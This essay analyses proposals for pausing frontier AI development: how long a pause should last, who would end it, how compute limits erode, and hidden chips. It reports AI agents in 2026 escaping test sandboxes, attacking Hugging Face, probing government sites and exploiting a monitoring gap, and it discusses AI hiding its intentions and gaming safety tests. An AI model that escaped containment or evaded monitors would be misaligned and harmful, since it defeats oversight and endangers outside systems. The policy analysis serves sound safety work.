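In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then enter a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. An AI pause could give people time for some of this, but it would not be a long reflection, because a pause that might collapse does not provide the security Ord wants first.

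Plan A leaves much of this reflection to AI. In Alexander's account, superintelligences solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions, then help human governments plan the future. One co-author has since conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and said he wishes they had thought about this more carefully. If AI can't do this reflection well, five years at the ceiling would leave people very little time to do it themselves.

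| Plan | Length | What it stops | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Ten years' delay to superintelligence | New training in 2029, and gains beyond top-expert level from 2035 | Alignment research, mostly by AI |
| **Plan S** (Lifland's version) | At least 3–5 years, then a slow restart | All gains in AI capabilities | Planning a safer restart |
| **MIRI's draft agreement** | Possibly decades | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Alignment research, mostly by people |
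| ***A Narrow Path*** | 20 years | Superintelligence | Institutions, then a science of intelligence |
| **The long reflection** | No fixed length | Irreversible choices about humanity's future | Moral and political debate |

### A decade or several?

Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he doesn't expect a deal to last. He puts the chance that it dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35% to 40%, and stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If a deal collapsed after three years, people would have far more alignment research under Plan A than under Plan S, because more capable AI would have been doing it for them.

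If the risk stayed the same every year, his estimate would imply a risk of 8% to 10% a year. A deal would then have about a 40% chance of still working after ten years and a 5% to 8% chance after thirty. Anyone who wants a halt of several decades therefore has to believe that the risk falls with time.

The risk of collapse might fall over time. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of collapse or serious decline before 2040 at around 50%, somewhat lower than a constant risk would imply, so it seems to expect a Plan A deal to grow more stable. Lifland thinks better AI could help, for example by making cheating easier to detect. A supporter of Plan S could equally say that a ban would grow more stable as countries got used to it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is still in force after more than sixty years, which shows that a partial ban can last. But the treaty resembles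 Plan A more than a complete halt, because it let the superpowers go on testing underground.

Critics who prefer Plan S worry instead that Plan A needs officials to keep making fine judgements about which systems are safe, while dozens of companies press for permission. They think governments could manage a simple rule against training new AI. One critic doubts that a single year without training would be enough to break the industry's momentum. Another argues that Plan A's extra risk would bring little benefit, because the tasks AI is good at are not the ones holding alignment research back. Lifland concedes that the opening phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that under Plan A people are more likely to cause a catastrophe by scaling too fast. Kokotajlo has said that Plan S might be the better plan.

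Plan A depends on whether AI at the level of top experts would be both safe enough to use and useful for alignment. If it would be both, a few years of its work could accomplish more than decades of human effort. If it would be useful but not safe enough, Plan A is reckless. If it would be safe but not useful, holding AI at that level for years would be an ordinary pause, except that much more hardware would be in place when it ended.

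Alexander adds that delay is dangerous because each year brings some chance of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or another disaster that aligned AI might prevent. As alignment research progresses, the danger from AI falls and these other dangers accumulate, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He thinks this point would come after decades rather than centuries. Lifland similarly says that even if a deal were very stable, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years. Both assume that alignment research would keep making progress, which Elmore's question leaves open.

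Lifland has also estimated how well different plans would turn out if the United States attempted them from early 2029. According to Hamamoto, Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of a great future, compared with 25% and 10% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The estimates support slowing down, but they omit Plan S, so they can't settle how long to wait.

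### More computing power or less?

The Consortium's members keep building data centres throughout the 2030s. The threshold for inspection in 2029 is 0.001% of world computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as many. Running at 40% of top speed, that much hardware could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit for an entire training run, in less than a tenth of a second.

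Tom Davidson calls this hardware "dry tinder", because a race to superintelligence after the deal broke down would be much faster than if there had never been a deal. He is especially concerned about a world in which a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented runaway improvement, because there the build-up would create a new danger. The plan's answer is that each country would place its new data centres where its rival could seize them, so that the owner would destroy its own chips if the deal collapsed.

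Thomas Larsen, who led the project, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if scaling quickly brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the data centres are doing, and the chips really would be destroyed in a breakdown. The last condition is the hardest to believe, because officials would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world during a crisis, just when it might seem most useful. Another reviewer thinks Davidson exaggerates the importance of speed, since people would know more about alignment by the time a race restarted. That objection is reasonable for a collapse in 2038, but not for one in 2031.

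A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, prefers what he calls Plan A*, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. He thinks this would often buy 15 to 30 years. It reverses the Consortium's approach. Historically, the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for a decade, better algorithms alone would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰). Plan A* can therefore work only if the chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress, by depriving researchers of the large experiments they need to find better methods. One participant in the debate estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a chip limit removed nine-tenths of each year's improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, the reduction over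 ten years would be only a factor of three, so the possible outcomes run from 3 to 59,000, a very wide range on which to base a treaty.

Other people want to restrict the spread of research ideas. In the discussion thread for the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances and penalties for spreading such research, roughly the opposite of Plan A's rule that companies publish it. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would both know the secret algorithm, so each could run it without the other finding out. The reader agreed that this would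 be very bad and said he mainly wanted to gain time.

### Should people become more intelligent first?

Some supporters of a long halt would use it to increase human intelligence, for instance through genetic selection of embryos, so that cleverer people could decide what to do about AI. One of them asked Kokotajlo why Plan S left this out. He replied, in the discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement, that enhancement was only one way to prepare the world for superintelligence, and that reliable lie detectors, better public debate and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe could also help. He said enhanced people might decide to race to superintelligence and, being more intelligent, would reach it sooner. He also worried that brain implants might damage people's judgement, and admitted he had been reluctant to raise enhancement because it would anger many readers.

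His critic thought those alternatives were obviously much weaker. He argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (45 points) lower, people might never notice that superintelligence was dangerous. If it were three standard deviations higher, they would probably see options that nobody sees now, and most of them would want to restrain anyone who tried to race. He compared building superintelligence today to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. His argument rested on a much gloomier view of alignment. He thought people might be further from solving it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

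Kokotajlo replied that he had been imagining a small group of exceptional children, not the whole population. He agreed that raising everyone's intelligence would be a much bigger change, but thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60, because the public would need at least two generations to accept it.

This argument depends mostly on timing. A child born from a selected embryo in the first year of a halt would be in her mid-twenties before she could contribute much to research. Embryo selection therefore could not affect a ten-year plan, and a thirty-year halt would give the first such researchers only a few years to work. A treatment that worked on adults would be much faster, but nobody has one. People who want enhancement to be central would first have to show that a halt could last several decades. They would also need a reason to expect cleverer people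 to agree with them about AI.

### What would a halt cost?

The economic cost of a pause depends mainly on what AI would otherwise have achieved. If AI would have raised yearly growth from 3% to 4%, a ten-year pause would leave the economy about 9% smaller than it could have been, which is a serious loss but a survivable one for a country. If AI would have brought growth of 50% a year, the economy could have been more than forty times larger without the pause. But AI that powerful would also justify much of the worry about it, so someone who predicts an enormous cost can't easily dismiss the danger.

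People could still benefit from existing AI during a halt. Semafor's reviewer argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if companies stopped developing better models today, as long as they built more data centres. The MIRI agreement would preserve much of this benefit because it lets people keep using existing applications. A strict limit on chips, as in Plan A*, would preserve less.

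Investors would suffer first and most visibly, because share prices reflect the profits people expect from future models. One commenter who considered dismantling the AI chip industry accepted that this would cause a huge stock-market crash and that compensating the companies would be expensive, but expected little effect on the rest of the economy. That seems too optimistic, because pension funds and ordinary savers also own shares, and a government paying compensation would have to raise the money.

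Alexander responds to the economic objection by saying that people who oppose a slowdown often hope for a cure for cancer by 2050, while Plan A would deliver one by 2035. The comparison is slightly unfair because it uses his own forecast for a slowdown but his opponents' forecast for a future without one. On his own view of the technology, an unrestricted race that went well might produce the cure even sooner. Plan A would therefore lead to some deaths that such a race would have prevented, even if everything in the plan worked. Alexander argues that a much lower risk of extinction or tyranny justifies this.

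A full halt would sacrifice more than Plan A, because nobody would have top-expert AI to speed up medical research or pay for a dividend. Its supporters could reply that people would also keep their jobs for longer, which many voters might prefer to a large payment from the government. But a treaty meant to last for decades would have to survive several elections in every democracy that signed it, and at each one patients and investors could question why the halt should continue.

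## Who would decide that a pause is over, and on what grounds?

During a pause, somebody needs the authority to tell patients and investors why it is continuing, and a reason to give them. People who propose an AI pause usually suggest a reason, such as the state of alignment research, but they write less about who would judge whether it still holds, or what happens if the judges disagree. Disagreement is likely, because the judges would probably be rival governments or people under pressure from companies that are losing money.

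### Four ways to end a pause

Governments could set a fixed date for a pause to end, or state conditions for ending it. They could also lift it in stages, or hold regular votes on whether to renew it. These methods differ most when nobody can agree on whether the pause should end.

| Way of ending | Example | If nobody can agree | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed date** | Finke's proposed five-year term | The pause ends | People who want to resume |
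| **Stated conditions** | The 2025 statement on superintelligence | The pause continues | People who want to stay paused |
| **Staged lifting** | Plan A's rising ceiling | The limit stays at its current step | People content with that step |
| **Renewal by vote** | Eisenhower's 1958 offer to extend the nuclear test halt one year at a time | The pause lapses | People who want to resume |

Suppose the United States and China run a pause jointly, and each is equally likely to want to continue or to stop, whatever the other wants. If both must agree to end the pause, it has a 75% chance of continuing, because it ends only when both want to stop. The chance falls to 25% if both must agree to renew it, even though neither government's view of the danger has changed.

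The number of parties who must agree also affects how easily a pause can end. Scher and colleagues put their draft treaty under an executive council that would start with the United States and China and could admit other powerful states later. They want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can respond quickly. If each member independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to lift a restriction, two members would both agree 64% of the time, but five would all agree only 33% of the time. Allies would tend to vote together, so the real difference would be smaller.

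A fixed end date is easy to apply, but it doesn't depend on what people have learned during the pause. If officials lift the pause in stages, each disagreement matters less because they only have to settle the next step. But they can't fully undo a step, because developers may already have copied the new models.

Drafters can combine these methods and change the default over time. For example, a treaty could keep a pause in force for its first five years unless both governments agreed to end it, then require a vote every two years to continue it. This would give some protection against a hasty restart early on and against a permanent halt later.

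### What the proposed conditions would require

The people who signed the 2025 statement wanted a broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. A survey could measure scientific consensus, but somebody would first have to decide which scientists to ask, how many must agree, and how small a risk counts as safe. These choices could change the result. Engineers at AI companies and their academic critics might give very different answers, and after a ten-year halt, many of the remaining specialists could owe their jobs to it.

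Expert opinion would also have to change a great deal. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. If "consensus" meant that nine in ten specialists put the risk below 1%, better alignment methods might eventually persuade them, but nobody can yet say what evidence would be enough.

Public support is easier to measure, with polls or referendums, but it can change within months, and the signatories did not say which countries' publics count. Support in the United States would mean little to a government in Asia that had also made its companies pause. The two requirements could also conflict. After the European Union gave its food safety authority the job of assessing GM crops, many national governments still would not vote to approve the products.

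The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause of no fixed length. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group gives two similar but distinct conditions for ending it. It first asks for a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. Later it suggests resuming when "provably safe AI becomes possible".

Proof is a much stricter standard than consensus. Mathematicians can prove that a program never writes outside its allotted memory because they can define that failure exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harming people, and training, rather than a programmer, sets a modern model's weights. PauseAI's second condition, if it literally means proof, may therefore be impossible to meet with the present kind of AI. The treaty body that PauseAI hopes for would have to decide which of the two conditions applied.

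PauseAI's proposal would let officials approve certain training runs during the pause if they could assure the runs' safety, so that researchers could gather evidence from bigger systems. But officials would need that assurance before a run, and the run would often be meant to provide it.

MIRI's conditions are more specific. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when:

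- alignment researchers have spent years solving problems successfully
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project exists and proceeds with due caution.

The council would presumably judge all four conditions. Because Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, a deadlock would leave the halt in place. Governments that wanted to meet the last two conditions could do so within a few years. Testers can try to steal a model or get dangerous instructions out of it, and anyone can see whether a joint project exists.

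The record of success is harder to establish. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at levels of ability where people could not recover from a failure. Researchers working under a cap of 10²⁴ operations can't build a record at those levels. At some point the council would have to bet that methods that worked on weaker systems will keep working on stronger ones. More research under the cap could improve the odds of that bet but not remove the need for it, however many years it continued.

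World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability before lifting the pause. These are reasonable worries, but each new condition gives opponents of lifting it another reason to refuse. It would be much easier for a government to certify that it has set up an unemployment scheme than that it has solved unemployment.

### Safety thresholds and the people who apply them

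Alaga and Schuett made a narrower proposal in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. Developers would resume once they had analysed the problem, put safeguards in place and reached certain "safety thresholds".

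Alaga and Schuett suggest that the tests for restarting should be more varied and harder to pass than the tests that trigger a pause. Suppose a model triggers a pause by completing 20% of a set of cyberattacks. To restart, the developer might have to get that figure below 2%, with safeguards switched on and using attacks the model has never seen. This gap would prevent a company from restarting after a trivial improvement and having to stop again a week later.

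Those percentages are invented, because Alaga and Schuett leave the thresholds undefined. They expect the decision to involve uncertainty and to require someone with some discretion to weigh technical, social and organisational factors together. Their condition is still the easiest of these to meet, since it concerns a known problem in particular models. It would be a poor test for ending a general halt, because developers could fix every danger the tests detect and miss one that nobody had thought to test for. They could also tune their models, deliberately or not, to pass the tests.

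The choice of judge is where Alaga and Schuett are most useful. They describe four arrangements:

- **Each developer decides for itself.** This is the easiest to set up, but companies whose own models passed would probably want to resume before the company whose model failed.
- **The developers decide together**, for instance by voting. Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. A company that has fallen behind might also favour a longer pause so that it could catch up.
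- **A single auditor decides** for every developer that has signed up. The tests would be consistent and less biased, though companies might refuse to give one organisation a decision that could cost them billions of dollars.
- **A regulator decides**, on an auditor's recommendation, and can fine companies that disobey. This needs a new law, or a broad reading of an old one.

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other options to the first. They find the shared auditor especially promising because it is fairly effective and fairly likely to happen. Three years later, a leading company paused some of its work and used the first option.

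### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for any task that let them execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to execute code and decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results.

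After the two weeks ended, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run. It wanted to do smaller training runs and tests first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that the company gave no timetable for resuming work on Astra, its next major model.

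OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. It also reports some encouraging results. In a test modelled on the July attack, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. The company did not present this result as the reason for restarting, so outsiders can't tell whether it had met the August condition about alignment or had mainly improved its security. OpenAI alone decided to restart, and it named no outside body that had to agree.

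The August pause ended in stages. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet around 20 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. Almost any new safeguard could satisfy that condition, because the only test is the company's own confidence.

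OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (the sealed-off environments they run in) and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. It reported that no route to the internet was trivial for agents to exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all.

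This was a better basis for resuming than the one in August, because OpenAI described a test that could have failed and in some respects did. But the company was still assessing its own work. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety evaluators, had reviewed its internal systems in a pilot study earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

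OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Until then, a competitor that trusted OpenAI's public statements could reasonably have believed that training was still paused. A delay like that would be a serious problem in a larger pause, and under an international agreement it could look like cheating.

Companies that judge for themselves can also reach different answers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, a few days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic concluded that it did not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but a shared auditor could have compared the two cases.

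### Turning a vague condition into a test

MIRI's first condition, a years-long record of solving alignment problems, would leave drafters much to decide. An invented version might read as follows.

Each year, the American standards centre CAISI and a Chinese counterpart secretly train 40 models just below the cap of 10²⁴ operations and give 20 of them a hidden harmful goal. Research teams that did not build the models, and do not know how many have such a goal, then have 60 days to find the ones that do.

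The teams pass if, three years in a row, they catch at least 19 of the 20 flawed models and wrongly flag no more than two of the others.

*The judge.* Singapore's AI Safety Institute keeps the answers and certifies the result by 30 June.

If the teams pass three times, the cap rises to 10²⁵ operations. If they fail, or the institute issues no certificate by the deadline, the cap stays where it is and the three-year period starts again. If either government withholds its models, the teams work only on the other government's models, so neither government can prolong the halt by refusing to take part.

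The three-year rule makes it harder for a weak method to pass by luck. A method that misses one flawed model in ten has about a 39% chance (0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) of catching at least 19 out of 20 in a single year, which is uncomfortably high, but only about a 6% chance of doing so three years running. A method that misses one in a hundred would succeed in all three years about 95% of the time. These figures ignore false accusations and assume that each model is an independent test. If the same trick could hide all 20 harmful goals, the evidence would be much weaker.

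The test would also be cheap. A run of 10²⁴ operations cost on the order of $1 million in 2023, so 40 of them would cost perhaps $40 million a year.

Passing would not show that anyone can align a superintelligence. Goals that people plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident during training, and a method that works at 10²⁴ operations may fail at 10²⁸. Passing would therefore raise the cap only tenfold, and the testers would then have to start again with larger models. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ would take four such steps, or at least twelve years if each took at least three. Anyone who thinks that is too slow could argue for specific changes, such as a two-year minimum or a lower pass mark.

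### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause might never end. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society's restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market, with no predictable end date.

His main reason is the demand for proof that AI is safe. Many people who want a pause fear that an AI could hide its intentions even from experts who examine it closely, in which case no examination could prove it safe. Barnett doubts that companies could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an extraordinary breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models. If ending a pause required such proof, governments would extend it by default.

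People who fear for their jobs, or who like things as they are, would also have reasons to keep a ban that others introduced for safety. Restarting would look more frightening every year, as better hardware built up and the likely jump in capabilities grew.

Barnett cites Germany as a precedent for a temporary halt that became a lasting ban. Germany ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up phasing it out completely. But it had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, which weakens the example. Barnett also cites the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, but that collapsed in 1961, and the treaty that followed still allowed underground tests.

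Barnett thinks the benefits of a pause would shrink and the harms would grow as it went on. The greatest harm could come from enforcement. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress might undo the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms would make dangerous training even cheaper. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments have not managed to eliminate even tax havens, which offer a much smaller temptation. He concludes that holding AI back for more than a few decades might take a worldwide police state, whose effects on society could outlast the pause.

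He does not think this settles every case. If an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would accept even a police state to prevent it. In 2023 he found the arguments for such a catastrophe too abstract and supported by little evidence from real systems. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have since provided some evidence, although escaping a test falls far short of taking over the world.

According to PauseAI's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, worries that people might one day become so concerned about AI that all development becomes taboo or illegal. Humanity would then never get the benefits of AI, and might suffer another disaster that AI could have helped it avoid. Bostrom did not think concern had reached that point.

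PauseAI answers that governments should state clearly when development should resume, and should ban only the largest general models, which would leave most AI research legal. Limiting the ban is a good answer, but stating a condition for resuming doesn't help much if that condition is provable safety, a standard Barnett expects nobody to meet.

His argument is weaker against conditions that don't require proof. The invented test above requires three good years, and Alaga and Schuett's thresholds require adequate safeguards. Officials lifted the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research when they had a review procedure, and scientists resumed most recombinant DNA work behind barriers they had hardly tested. Both groups accepted far less than proof. With AI, the greater danger may be that governments do the same, because companies and voters want the benefits.

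Scher and colleagues argue for preparing for a very long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary, but that world leaders could end sooner if alignment turned out to be easier. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They also expect governments to need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

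This reasoning depends on people being able to end a long halt at any time. Barnett argues that they may be unable to, because institutions and habits grow up around a ban. Having the ban expire after a set number of years unless it is renewed would help, probably much more than a promise to review it.

Scher and colleagues also dispute the prediction that a halt would lead to a police state. They agree that home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring those computers would be wrong. They would instead restrict research on algorithms, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Monitoring that many specialists is intrusive, but far less so than monitoring everyone. They add that an unrestricted race could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, which they consider a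 greater threat to freedom. Their answer depends on the research ban working for decades. If it failed slowly, governments would have to choose, as Barnett describes, between ever wider surveillance and letting the halt collapse.

How long to wait also depends on whose interests count, and Bostrom has explored very different answers. In 2003 he considered everyone who might ever live if humanity spread through space. On that view, a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he considers mainly people alive now, most of whom will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal illness. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before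 using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

A simplified calculation shows why the second approach favours short pauses. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, then a year's delay is worth it for people now alive only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points or more. Suppose that five years of research would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, or two points a year. Waiting would then be worthwhile. If the next ten years would reduce it only from 10% to 8%, or 0.2 points a year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would still wait at that point, perhaps for a very long time.

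The evaluators in charge of a pause could estimate roughly how fast the risk was falling, but they could not work out from test results how much weight to give to people who have not been born. Governments would have to decide that themselves, preferably before they chose the conditions for ending the pause.

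## What if a pause fails or ends all at once?

A pause can also end before anyone has met its exit conditions. Better technology can gradually make the pause's limits ineffective, or a government can suddenly lift it under political pressure. A member can break the rules in secret or announce that it is leaving. Each failure leaves a different amount of time to react, so each needs its own preparation.

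| Failure | Warning sign | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual erosion** | Models trained under the cap pass tests that only larger models used to pass | Lower the cap on a fixed schedule and tighten the limits on chips |
| **Sudden lifting** | A bill or election pledge to end the pause while its exit conditions remain unmet | Follow a schedule already in law, which raises the cap in steps and keeps the inspectors |
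| **Secret violation** | Inspectors can't account for chips, or a whistleblower reports an undeclared project | Demand an inspection within days and apply penalties agreed in advance |
| **Open withdrawal** | A member stops admitting inspectors, or a leading candidate promises to leave | Use the notice period for talks, impose sanctions and prepare a slow resumption |

Governments could improvise some of this. They could agree on sanctions within weeks, for example, but couldn't quickly rebuild an inspectorate they had already dismissed.

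### How better methods erode a limit

A fixed cap on training compute weakens as researchers find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². If the historical threefold yearly improvement continued, a model that took 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would take a hundredth as many after about 4.2 years. It would then fit under the monitoring limit, and anyone could train it on the 16 chips that the treaty lets people keep unmonitored. At a sixfold yearly improvement, this would take about 2.6 years.

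Nobody knows the rate precisely. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, slightly below the sixfold rate. At that pace, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about 4.4 years, with a range of 2.8 to 7.8. The estimate used models released up to 2023, before AI systems did much of the research themselves, so it may understate the rate in the late 2020s.

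Cheaper chips add to the problem. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, says the price of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. If that continued for five years while methods improved threefold each year, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $700 at the end. He also says the price of running a model falls by 98% a year, but that figure reflects smaller models and cheaper chips as well as better methods, so it doesn't measure how fast training improves.

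Governments could keep lowering the cap, and Scher and colleagues would let them change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect. But to hold capabilities steady against a threefold improvement each year, they would have to cut both thresholds by two-thirds annually. After 4.2 years, the monitoring limit would be 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in about three days, and inspectors could hardly watch every computer that powerful.

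All these figures assume that research continues at its usual pace during the pause. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold fall would take about eleven years. That would greatly help a ten-year pause, but no government has tried to slow a whole field of research this way, so the size of the effect is a guess.

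### Does an overhang make a pause counterproductive?

The same progress can create an overhang. Suppose companies have enough hardware for a run of 10²⁶ operations when a cap of 10²⁴ takes effect, and methods then become three times as efficient each year. After five years, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, so even under the cap, companies could build more capable models than any that existed when the pause began. Abolishing the cap overnight would let them use a hundred times as many operations in a run, achieving what once took 2.4 × 10²⁸. If they had also built ten times as much hardware during the pause, they could use a thousand times as many.

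Some people argue that the risk of a sudden end makes a pause counterproductive. When progress is steady, developers can find and correct a problem in one model before they build a slightly more capable one. If a pause ends suddenly, several competing companies might skip the intermediate steps in the same month. Something similar happened in 1961, when the nuclear test moratorium ended and the Soviet Union quickly tested nearly three years' worth of new designs.

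But without a pause, companies would have used the same methods years earlier, probably with more hardware. A pause that ends abruptly is worse than no pause only if the abrupt end does more harm than the extra years do good. That is unlikely if researchers learned a lot about alignment in those years, but possible if politicians spent the whole time arguing about the exit conditions.

The size of the overhang also depends on the rules. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, and researchers who can't run large experiments will probably find fewer improvements. Plan A prevents much of the drop in chip buying, because its members keep building data centres while they hold software back.

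In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would run if the deal collapsed. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, then another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than in 2030 if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

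Software would build up too. Companies must publish their new algorithms, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a government that broke the deal could start using the forbidden ones almost at once. Meanwhile more companies and countries would acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a rival's secret project would be tempted to start its own first.

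How much the chip build-up matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without it. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly raise the risk. The build-up matters far more if scarce chips would otherwise have kept the risk down to 10%. People who are very pessimistic about alignment can therefore accept Plan A's build-up more easily than moderate pessimists can.

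Davidson leans towards the reverse approach, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres, and capabilities rise slowly through better software. The main drawback is that capable small models might reason in a form that people can't read, whereas a large model can more easily write out its reasoning in words. Software is also more likely to leak. But he argues that governments should start with this approach because they could switch from software to hardware later by allowing more data centres, while switching the other way would mean destroying a lot of very expensive property.

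This argument is persuasive about chips but less so about algorithms, which nobody can withdraw once they have spread. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only with large amounts of computing power. This would help if researchers could reliably find such methods. He is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

Whichever approach they chose, governments could prepare for political pressure to end the pause early. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure to lift a general pause would be much greater. The law that begins a pause could limit any early lifting to a tenfold increase in the cap, with another tenfold increase six months later if inspectors find no serious problem. In the example above, this would split the hundredfold jump into two steps. A legislature could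 repeal the schedule, but its members would have to vote openly for an abrupt end.

### Hidden chips

A government might instead run a secret project while claiming to keep the pause. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that, with 1.5% of chips hidden, such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That 1.5% is closer to a bad case than a best guess. The group also modelled how much of the world's AI computing power China could hide if it began preparing a year before the deal and the United States carried out its part competently. The 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4%. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo similarly believes that about 99% of this power is in large data centres whose owners could declare them.

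One reader asked why a secret project would need ten years when superintelligence was only about a year away at the start of the pause, especially if companies had to publish their research. A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Suppose building superintelligence would take one year using all the AI chips that exist when the pause begins. A project with 1.5% of those chips would need 67 years if methods stayed the same. If methods improved threefold a year and the project could use every improvement, it would need less than four years. It would need more than ten years only if methods improved by no more than about 35% a year.

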